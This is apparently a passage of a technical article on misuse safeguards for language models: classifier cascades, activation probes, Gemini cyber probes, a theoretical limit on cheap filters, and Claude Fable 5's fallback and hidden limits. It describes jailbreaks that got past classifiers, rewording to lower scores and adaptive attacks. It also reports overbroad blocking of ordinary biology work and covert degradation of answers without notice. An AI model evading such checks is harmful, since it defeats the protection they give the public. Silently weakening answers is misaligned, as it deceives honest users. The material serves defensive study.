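If running the second classifier on an exchange takes 1 unit of compute, running the first takes about 0.33. The second reads only a tenth of the traffic, so it adds an average of 0.10 units per exchange. The total is about 0.43 units, 77% of it from the first classifier, compared with 1 unit if the second classifier read every exchange by itself.

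The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of the reduction came from switching to a newer classifier with more efficient software, which cut compute by a factor of three. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

Red-teamers found five serious failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No attack in the paid programme got the model to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

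The first stage looks for signs of an attack. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a two-stage system at OpenAI, where the first classifier only determines whether a message is about biology. Filtering by topic is a simpler task for a small model, but it sends harmless biology messages, such as students' homework questions, to the second stage.

### A linear probe on the guarded model

With the first classifier responsible for three-quarters of the remaining cost, the next step was to replace it with something cheaper. While Claude processes a conversation, it computes activations that it normally discards. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of those activations and converts it into a probability of harm. After token $t$, it computes

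$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(z_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at that token, $W$ is a list of learned weights of the same length, and $b$ is a learned constant. The raw score $z_t$, called a logit, can be any number, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The logit is $3-0.5-1=1.5$, which $\sigma$ converts to a probability of 82%.

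In the real probe, $\psi_t$ joins the activations from every layer of the model. This gave an attack success rate of about 1.4% on a set of recorded attacks, and using fewer layers gave worse results.

A probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or $2\times46\times4{,}096\approx377{,}000$ operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so few only because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. Every new model therefore needs its own probe, whereas a separate classifier can guard any model.

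### Smoothing and the softmax-weighted loss

Qwen3Guard-Stream deals with odd tokens by waiting for a second flag. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's logits over the last 16 tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}$$

If one token has a logit of 8 and the other 15 have logits of −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 20%. Without averaging, the token with a logit of 8 would have given a probability of over 99.9%. Averages over far fewer or far more tokens worked less well. In use, the system switches to an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

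As with any streaming guard, a probe has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges start with the same 100 harmless tokens and only one later turns harmful, the ordinary loss trains the probe to score 1 throughout the harmful exchange and 0 throughout the other. The probe must give the shared tokens the same score in both, so the loss there is lowest at 0.5, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. In use, such a probe would score many harmless openings as suspicious.

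StreamGuard's training encourages this kind of forecast, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's more detailed labels avoid it. Cunningham and colleagues keep the simple labels and change how much each token counts:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t=16}^{T}w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=16}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The weights $w_t$ are a softmax of the probe's own smoothed logits, with the temperature $\tau$ set to 1. Tokens where the probe sees signs of harm get most of the weight, and tokens that it considers harmless get almost none. (The sum starts at the 16th token so that every average covers a full window.)

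Suppose an exchange has three scored positions with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3. The probe classifies the first two positions as harmless and the last as harmful. The softmax gives the last position 99.8% of the weight.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe scored it correctly, with low scores for the harmless beginning and a high score for the harmful ending. Equal weights would penalise the low early scores heavily, while the softmax weights barely penalise them. If the exchange is harmless, the high final score is a false alarm. In a streaming system, one false alarm is enough to block the rest of the answer, and the softmax weights triple the penalty.

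A probe that gives low scores everywhere is still penalized on harmful exchanges. The weights always add up to 1, so if all three logits in a harmful exchange were −4, the loss would be 4.02. Reducing it requires a higher score somewhere in the exchange, and raising the score where harmful exchanges differ from harmless ones adds the least loss on the harmless ones.

Smoothing and softmax weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it more than either did alone. The combination also performed better than the running-maximum method from the first version.

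### Two kinds of evidence are better than one

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with the two external classifiers from the cascade, on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger one. It flagged more harmless scientific questions, however, which is a drawback if its flags lead directly to refusals. (Google has tested probes for a similar purpose on its Gemini models.)

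The best results came from averaging the logits of the probe and the larger classifier. These two ranked the attacks less similarly than the two external classifiers did, so each caught some attacks that the other missed. Combining the two external classifiers took more compute but brought only a modest gain. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for scoring, which slightly inflates the results, but a plain average did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

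The recorded attacks were fixed, so nobody could adapt them to the probe. The test also counted an attack as blocked if the detector fired at any point, even if the user would already have seen something harmful. The attacks' true success rates may therefore be higher.

### The production system

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

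$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the classifier's score slightly outweighs the probe's, and the result is $1.10-1.35=-0.25$, a probability of 44%.

The table compares the four systems. The compute column covers the safeguards alone, with the first version set to 100%.

| System | Compute | Serious failures / red-team queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | Real requests refused |
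|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Two changes account almost exactly for the drop from 27.8% to 3.5%. The probe uses almost no compute, which eliminates the first stage's 77% share of the overhead and leaves 6.4%. It also sends only 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage instead of 10%, which reduces the 6.4% to 3.5%.

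Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the safeguards add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, far less than the 44% that Safe Latent Diffusion added to image generation. On this measure, probes also do better than StreamGuard or HaloGuard, which need a separate network to process every token.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without acting on them. Out of 1 million requests, the probe would escalate about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 500. The second stage therefore clears about 99% of the requests the probe flags, all of which would be blocked if the probe worked alone at the same threshold.

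Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, including any harmful ones. The false-positive rate can't be higher than that, though most of the refusals may be mistakes. If 100 of the million requests were harmful, as in the earlier hypothetical service, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be of harmless ones.

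Anthropic also presents the new refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. The 0.38% was a statistically insignificant increase in refusals, measured with rules that covered only chemical weapons. The rebuilt first version, with CBRN rules, refused 0.073% of requests, so a closer comparison gives a drop of about a third. The final system refuses 140 more requests per million than the cascade did without a probe, so the probe's clearest benefit is the compute it saves.

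### One failure in 198,000 queries

The final system has the lowest failure rate in the table, but that rate is based on a single failure, which a red-teamer took 30 hours to find. One failure in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the rates of all the other systems in the table. If the final system were no better than the first version, it would average 3.7 failures in 198,000 queries and have one or none about 12% of the time.

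The evidence is better for reading the prompt and answer together, which all three later systems do. Combined, they had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first version's rate. But for the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers practice questions with grading guides, and raised the rewards for universal attacks. These changes may have made the later tests harder for the classifiers to pass, in which case the table understates the improvement. Successive queries from one red-teamer are also far from independent, so simple statistics understate the uncertainty in all these rates.

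All the tests concern CBRN questions, so they don't show how well the design would detect fraud, harassment or requests for malicious code, where harmful and legitimate requests may look much more alike. Anthropic also wrote the rules, trained the classifiers, chose the questions and ran the red-teaming. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because the classifiers and the guarded models' weights are not public.

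### What outside testers found

Government testers have attacked the classifiers with more access than the public has. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) early versions of the classifiers, unguarded models for comparison and, in some cases, the classifiers' scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic restructured the whole system instead of just patching the attack.

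On 17 February 2026, a month after the second version appeared, UK AISI published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks. It succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attacks also worked on biological questions that UK AISI had not used to develop them, though it counted the best of 50 tries for each question.

The classifiers may still be useful despite both results. Davies (2025), a UK AISI researcher, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that testers could break every frontier system they tried. But they needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Safeguards like these make an attack slower and harder, which may deter an amateur, but they don't make it impossible.

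Automation is now reducing the time red-teaming takes again. Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in October 2026 that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the people who entered its bug bounties. The test covered eight questions on each of three generations of production classifiers for biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

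This weakens the case for judging a safeguard by how long people take to break it. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still maintained in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak against its newer model, Claude Mythos. When most of the search is done by hand, such a record may reflect the searchers' limits more than the classifiers' strength. Automated attacks also help the defender, since Anthropic can run them before release and use the results as training data.

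### When the classifiers are not running

The system can fail even when its classifiers work correctly. During the first bug bounty, Sharma and colleagues traced what looked like a universal jailbreak to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had detected harm.

A much larger lapse came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's account, in which the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of flagged conversations that could have revealed the problem.

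Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent over those eleven months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which Anthropic's own teams had produced 757. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. The review found little sign of misuse for so much traffic, but Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. In this case the company hosting the model had removed the filter by mistake, whereas the concern with the Stable Diffusion safety checker was that users would remove it.

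Anthropic has since added a check that runs right after Claude responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation, reusing the computation it has already done. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Refusing every flagged request would block 10,000 of every million harmless requests, but these assessments only help decide which conversations people should review.

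## Probes in Gemini: cheap screening and its limits

Google DeepMind also screens requests with probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect when a user asks Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

These probes check only the prompt. After Gemini processes it, the probe scores the activations from one layer halfway through the network, and the system decides whether to start generating an answer. Blocking a request at this point saves the compute of writing one but, like any check on the prompt alone, doesn't account for what the model would have written. Anthropic's production probe checks the whole exchange and uses every layer.

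Requests for cyberattacks are hard to separate from legitimate work, because a developer who asks where a program is vulnerable may want to fix it. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a review of recent research, describes this as a harder area than the CBRN questions that Anthropic's classifiers cover.

### Why averaging fails on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. Users can send Gemini about a million tokens at once, such as a whole software project followed by a question, and a probe trained on short prompts may fail on inputs that long.

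The simplest probe gives each token $j$ a score $z_j$ and averages the scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}z_j$$

Suppose each harmless token scores −1, one strongly harmful token scores 20, and the probe flags any prompt whose average score is above zero. In a 10-token prompt, the average is $(20-9)/10=1.1$, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token prompt, the average is $(20-9{,}999)/10{,}000\approx-1.0$, so the prompt passes. The request is just as harmful, but the extra harmless tokens lower the average.

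An attention probe uses a weighted average instead of a plain one and learns which tokens to weight most. It takes a longer prompt to dilute a harmful token this way, but a long enough one still does. If the harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it has 99% of the total weight in a 10-token prompt, 9% in a 10,000-token prompt and 0.1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

### Taking the maximum

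The MultiMax probe keeps only the highest score. It has several scoring rules, called heads, which can respond to different signs of harm, and it adds up each head's maximum:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\,z_{h,j}$$

When a probe judges a prompt by its highest token score, extra harmless text can't lower that score, but it does raise the chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a 10-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of causing a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt is almost certain to cause one.

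The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for most of their experiments averages over short stretches of text and takes the highest of those averages. It slides a window of 10 tokens along the prompt and computes

$$f_{\text{rolling}}=\max_{t}\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j z_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$. (This is the formula for one head, and the probe has ten.) They took the idea of a maximum over rolling averages from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) and added the attention weights.

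The table continues the invented example, with one head and equal attention weights. The last row adds a harmless prompt in which one stray token scores 8.

| Prompt | Average | Maximum | Highest 10-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful token among 10 | 1.1 | 20 | 1.1 |
| One harmful token among 10,000 | −1.0 | 20 | 1.1 |
| One stray token among 10,000, harmless | −1.0 | 8 | −0.1 |

The rolling average gives a harmful token the same score in a long prompt as in a short one, and the scores of neighbouring tokens cancel out a stray high score. A longer prompt still has more windows that could trigger a false alarm, so the method reduces false alarms without removing their cause.

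### Results on long and short prompts

Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by surrounding harmful and harmless requests with code from public software projects. They also tested ordinary short coding prompts and attacks that another language model had rewritten to hide their purpose. The last column is a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets, with by far the most weight on false alarms for ordinary users.

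| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short coding prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling-average probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
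| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack. MultiMax caught nearly all of them but flagged about 8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. The rolling-average probe avoided both extremes. Language models can also fail on long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the long attacks.

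Every probe that Kramár and colleagues tested had a higher weighted error than both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.2%), which contradicts their claim that one probe outperformed all the language models. Flash Lite was the only language model that did worse than the best probes. The probes were especially weak on conversations that turn harmful over several messages, where the rolling-average probe missed 26% of attacks and Flash missed 14%.

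The weighted error also depends on the weight given to a missed attack. The paper states weights of 5 for a missed attack, 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question and 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, but the published totals match the individual error rates only if a missed attack has a weight of 2. With the stated weight of 5, the rolling-average probe's error would be about 4.2% and Flash's about 3.1%, so Flash's lead would be larger.

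The threshold the developers set for the probe depends on these weights. With a lower weight on missed attacks, the rolling-average probe flagged 0.2% of short coding prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of plain short attacks instead of 9%, and 70% of rewritten attacks instead of 42%.

### Other ways to handle long prompts

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than changing the formula, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the processors' memory, so the training program must repeatedly load them in pieces. A provider training a single probe may accept this cost, but it matters more to a provider comparing thousands of designs.

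Kramár and colleagues started with a simple attention probe and searched for better designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 designs, the best one missed 4.8% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.5%. The search arrived at taking a maximum on its own.

A probe can also keep a running summary of the conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built such a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. A small recurrent network updates the fixed-size summary after each token of the prompt or answer. They trained the probe on about a million labelled passages, and its accuracy was still improving when they had used all the data.

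This probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, compared with 1.62% for an attention probe. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. That comparison favors the probe, because it also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%). For whole sessions, the detection rates were nearly equal, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. Detection declined as the text before a passage grew longer, although the longest conversations may also have differed in content.

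### A cascade with two thresholds

At a false-positive rate of 0.7%, the rolling-average probe would block about 7,000 of every million ordinary coding prompts if it worked alone. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the rest. With a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and an upper threshold $\tau_2$, the rule for a prompt with probe score $f$ is:

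- if $f\le\tau_1$, let Gemini answer;
- if $\tau_1<f<\tau_2$, have a language model classify the prompt;
- if $f\ge\tau_2$, block the prompt.

For example, with thresholds of −3 and 4, a prompt that scores −5 goes straight through, one that scores 6 is blocked, and one that scores 1 goes to the language model. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe can't block anything by itself, because a larger classifier reads every exchange that the probe flags.

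The two thresholds don't have to be equally far from the probe's usual cut-off. Kramár and colleagues tried every pair on a validation set and kept the pairs with the lowest error for each level of cost.

The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than using Flash on every prompt. When the probe is very confident, it is sometimes right about prompts that Flash misjudges, so sending Flash a larger share increased the error.

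The settings' confidence intervals are wide and most of them overlap, so the evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. There is stronger evidence that it can come close to Flash's accuracy at a much lower cost.

### What a probe costs to run

Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs over 10,000 times less than a language-model classifier, and that a cascade that beats Flash costs roughly one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone.

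The one-fiftieth figure doesn't follow from the 8%. If the language model reads 8% of prompts and they are of average length, the cascade costs about one-twelfth as much as sending the model every prompt. A cost of one-fiftieth would mean sending about 2%, or sending prompts that are much shorter than average. An appendix to the paper gives about 3% for the best cascade, and any of these figures would be a large saving.

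Such estimates cover only arithmetic, but a probe can also slow a service in other ways. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four GPUs for 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the GPUs, the system produced 4.8% less text per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more GPUs. A probe that reads only the prompt, like Gemini's, doesn't have to hold back the answer token by token.

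### Attackers who adapt

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Better probe designs solved most of the long-prompt problem but helped much less with disguised requests. The rolling-average probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, only five percentage points less than the simple averaging probe.

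It did much better on jailbreaks that were already public, missing 2.4% of them, while Flash missed 8.7%. A probe's results on known attacks can therefore be misleading about how it will handle new ones.

The automated attacker in these experiments was not very sophisticated. Over ten rounds, telling it which attempts had failed worked no better than letting it make ten independent attempts. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%. A skilled person or a better automated system might succeed considerably more often.

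Alfano and colleagues report a much lower figure. They replayed attacks that an outside company's automated system had made against Beam, and the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking system had never received feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it. Even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

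### A theoretical limit on cheap filters

Some failures may be unavoidable for a filter that is much cheaper than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that there can be models for which no such filter recognises every harmful prompt. Their main theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but that nobody can solve without a fixed, much longer computation. This is a standard assumption in cryptography, but it is unproved.
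- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Developers can query the model while they train the filter, but in use the filter has no access to the model's internals.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.

Under these assumptions, for any source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that the filter can't tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. If the filter blocks 0.1% of the harmless prompts, it will also block only about 0.1% of the harmful ones. More training data wouldn't help, because the filter lacks the computing time to find the difference.

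Ball and colleagues argue that the speed assumption is realistic. If a filter were as powerful as the model, a provider could deploy the filter's model instead, but would then have to make that model safe. A cascade partly avoids this problem by running a powerful classifier on a small share of prompts. But if its first stage is a text filter that uses little compute, the theorem applies to that stage, and a harmful prompt that passes it never reaches the powerful classifier.

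The theorem proves that a suitable model exists, but not that Gemini or any other real model is one. It also doesn't show how often people would send such prompts, or that filters fail on the plainly worded requests that make up much of ordinary misuse. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that people had considered theoretical.

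They also prove that a filter can fail to recognise a harmful answer even if it has more computing time than the model, in a setting where neither can directly check whether an answer is harmful.

The main theorem doesn't cover probes because they read the model's internals. If the model has to do a long computation to understand a hidden request, a probe might detect the result without repeating it. This doesn't prove that probes are secure, and a probe that reads the internals only while the model processes the prompt, like Gemini's, misses any part of the computation that the model does while writing its answer.

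## Claude Fable 5: blocking, fallback and hidden limits in a commercial product

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one language model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations, mainly ones that defend important software. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, went to everyone. Comparing the two gives some idea of what ordinary users lose because of the safeguards.

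### A weaker model instead of a refusal

According to Anthropic, Fable 5's visible classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). They extend the company's earlier Constitutional Classifiers. When a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, the system passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. This is called fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that developers who reach Fable 5 through the API get a refusal with a reason unless they turn on fallback.

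Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags fell at random, a 5% session rate would mean about one in 390 requests was flagged. The last version of Constitutional Classifiers refused about one in 2,000 requests. Fable's classifiers cover more subjects, which would explain some of the difference.

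The average also hides large differences between users. Someone who only edited marketing copy might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen one on nearly every request, because Anthropic set Fable to fall back for most biology and chemistry requests. These included questions about interpreting lab results, what a symptom might mean and ordinary biology coursework.

The cybersecurity classifiers try to make finer distinctions. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

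| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

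On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark of command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. If Fable did as well as Mythos whenever no classifier triggered, the 3.7-point gap between them came entirely from the trials that fell back, which must have scored nearly 18 points lower on average than they would have with Mythos. Mythos leads Opus by only 5.3 points overall, so switching models partway through a task may do extra damage, or the classifiers may trigger most often on the tasks where Mythos has its largest lead. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, the safeguards lowered Fable's score by only 0.3 points.

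### Wide margins at launch

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that many of the blocked requests would be harmless.

The main reason was speed, as Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In biology, Anthropic also no longer trusted its older approach of blocking only a narrow set of questions about weapons, because the new model could help well-funded teams with research that looks legitimate.

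A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores a harmful request at 0.9, and an attacker rewords it so that the score falls to 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would let the reworded request through, while a threshold of 0.4 would block it, along with every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its own tests, the company found that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so falling back to Opus 4.8 would have done little to keep that information from users.

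Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The hidden limit on AI development

A fourth safeguard limited Fable 5's help with "frontier LLM development", such as building systems to train large language models or designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic was concerned that the model could speed up other companies' work on powerful models that might lack comparable safeguards. In these cases Fable 5 did not fall back to another model, and the user received no notice.

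Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage that disclosed this, which Anthropic has since replaced. The passage lists prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of ways to limit the model's effectiveness, so it doesn't establish which of them Anthropic used.

The first two leave the weights alone. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights, often called an adapter. In one common form, the adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ to

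$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ of size 4,096 × 8 and $A$ of size 8 × 4,096, the adapter contains only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A server can keep $W$ in memory and add $BA$ only when a classifier flags a request. An adapter is therefore a weight-modifying method that a provider can switch on at inference time. The flagged request runs on different effective weights, while everyone else's requests run on the original ones.

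Anthropic reports that early prototypes of these limits caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase those signs of distress.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 of every million requests, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This caps the number of requests that could be limited by mistake, but it doesn't show how many of the 300 concerned frontier development. A company that builds training systems could have a far higher share of its requests affected.

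Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports several different complaints:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way, and described Anthropic as "anti-science".
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, argued that the policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
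- Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, which would increase the imbalance of power.
- Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that the limits would hold back work on diseases such as cancer wherever it depended on AI research.

Lambert's *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, accepts that few users would notice because the share of traffic is small, but focuses on those few because of their role in spreading AI. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more generally that even if a company publishes a detailed description of how it trains its model to behave, a safeguard added at inference time can override that behaviour. Forethought therefore wants companies to make guarantees about inference as seriously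 as they do about training.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. It had believed it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. The company called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests about frontier development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like those about biology. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

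### What users and attackers learn

The dispute turned on how much a safeguard should reveal. A provider can respond to a flagged request in three ways:

| Response | What the user gets | What the user learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A notice, often with a reason | A safeguard stopped the request | The attempt failed |
| Visible fallback | A weaker model's answer and a notice | A safeguard stopped the request, and another model answered | The attempt failed |
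| Hidden degradation | A worse answer under the original model's name | Nothing, unless the answer is obviously bad | Little, unless the attacker can check the answer |

Refusal and visible fallback give an attacker the same information, because both show whether an attempt got past the classifier. Fallback is better for a user whose request was harmless, since a weaker model's answer is usually more useful than none. It is a poor choice if the weaker model's answer could also cause harm.

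Anthropic's original reasoning had some force, because hidden degradation deprives an attacker of a clear signal. But this safeguard was aimed largely at expert engineers, who can often run the code they receive and measure how well it works. They may therefore be the users most likely to notice a weakened answer.

Quietly weakening answers harms honest users much more. Like a user whose image has been steered, someone who gets a weakened answer may never find out, and may spend days building on it. The provider also misses the complaints that would help it find false positives.

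When a provider discloses that hidden limits exist but doesn't show when they apply, a researcher who gets a bad answer about training a model cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or the provider weakened the answer. The limits did not affect 99.97% of requests, but the users who made those requests had no assurance of this. Visible fallback avoids this problem and makes independent testing easier. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how the institute's evaluation software records which model produced each answer, so a tester can avoid attributing Opus's answers to Fable.

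### Retraining the biology classifier

In August, Anthropic narrowed the broadest of the visible safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in much more detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. Anthropic then generated new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier.

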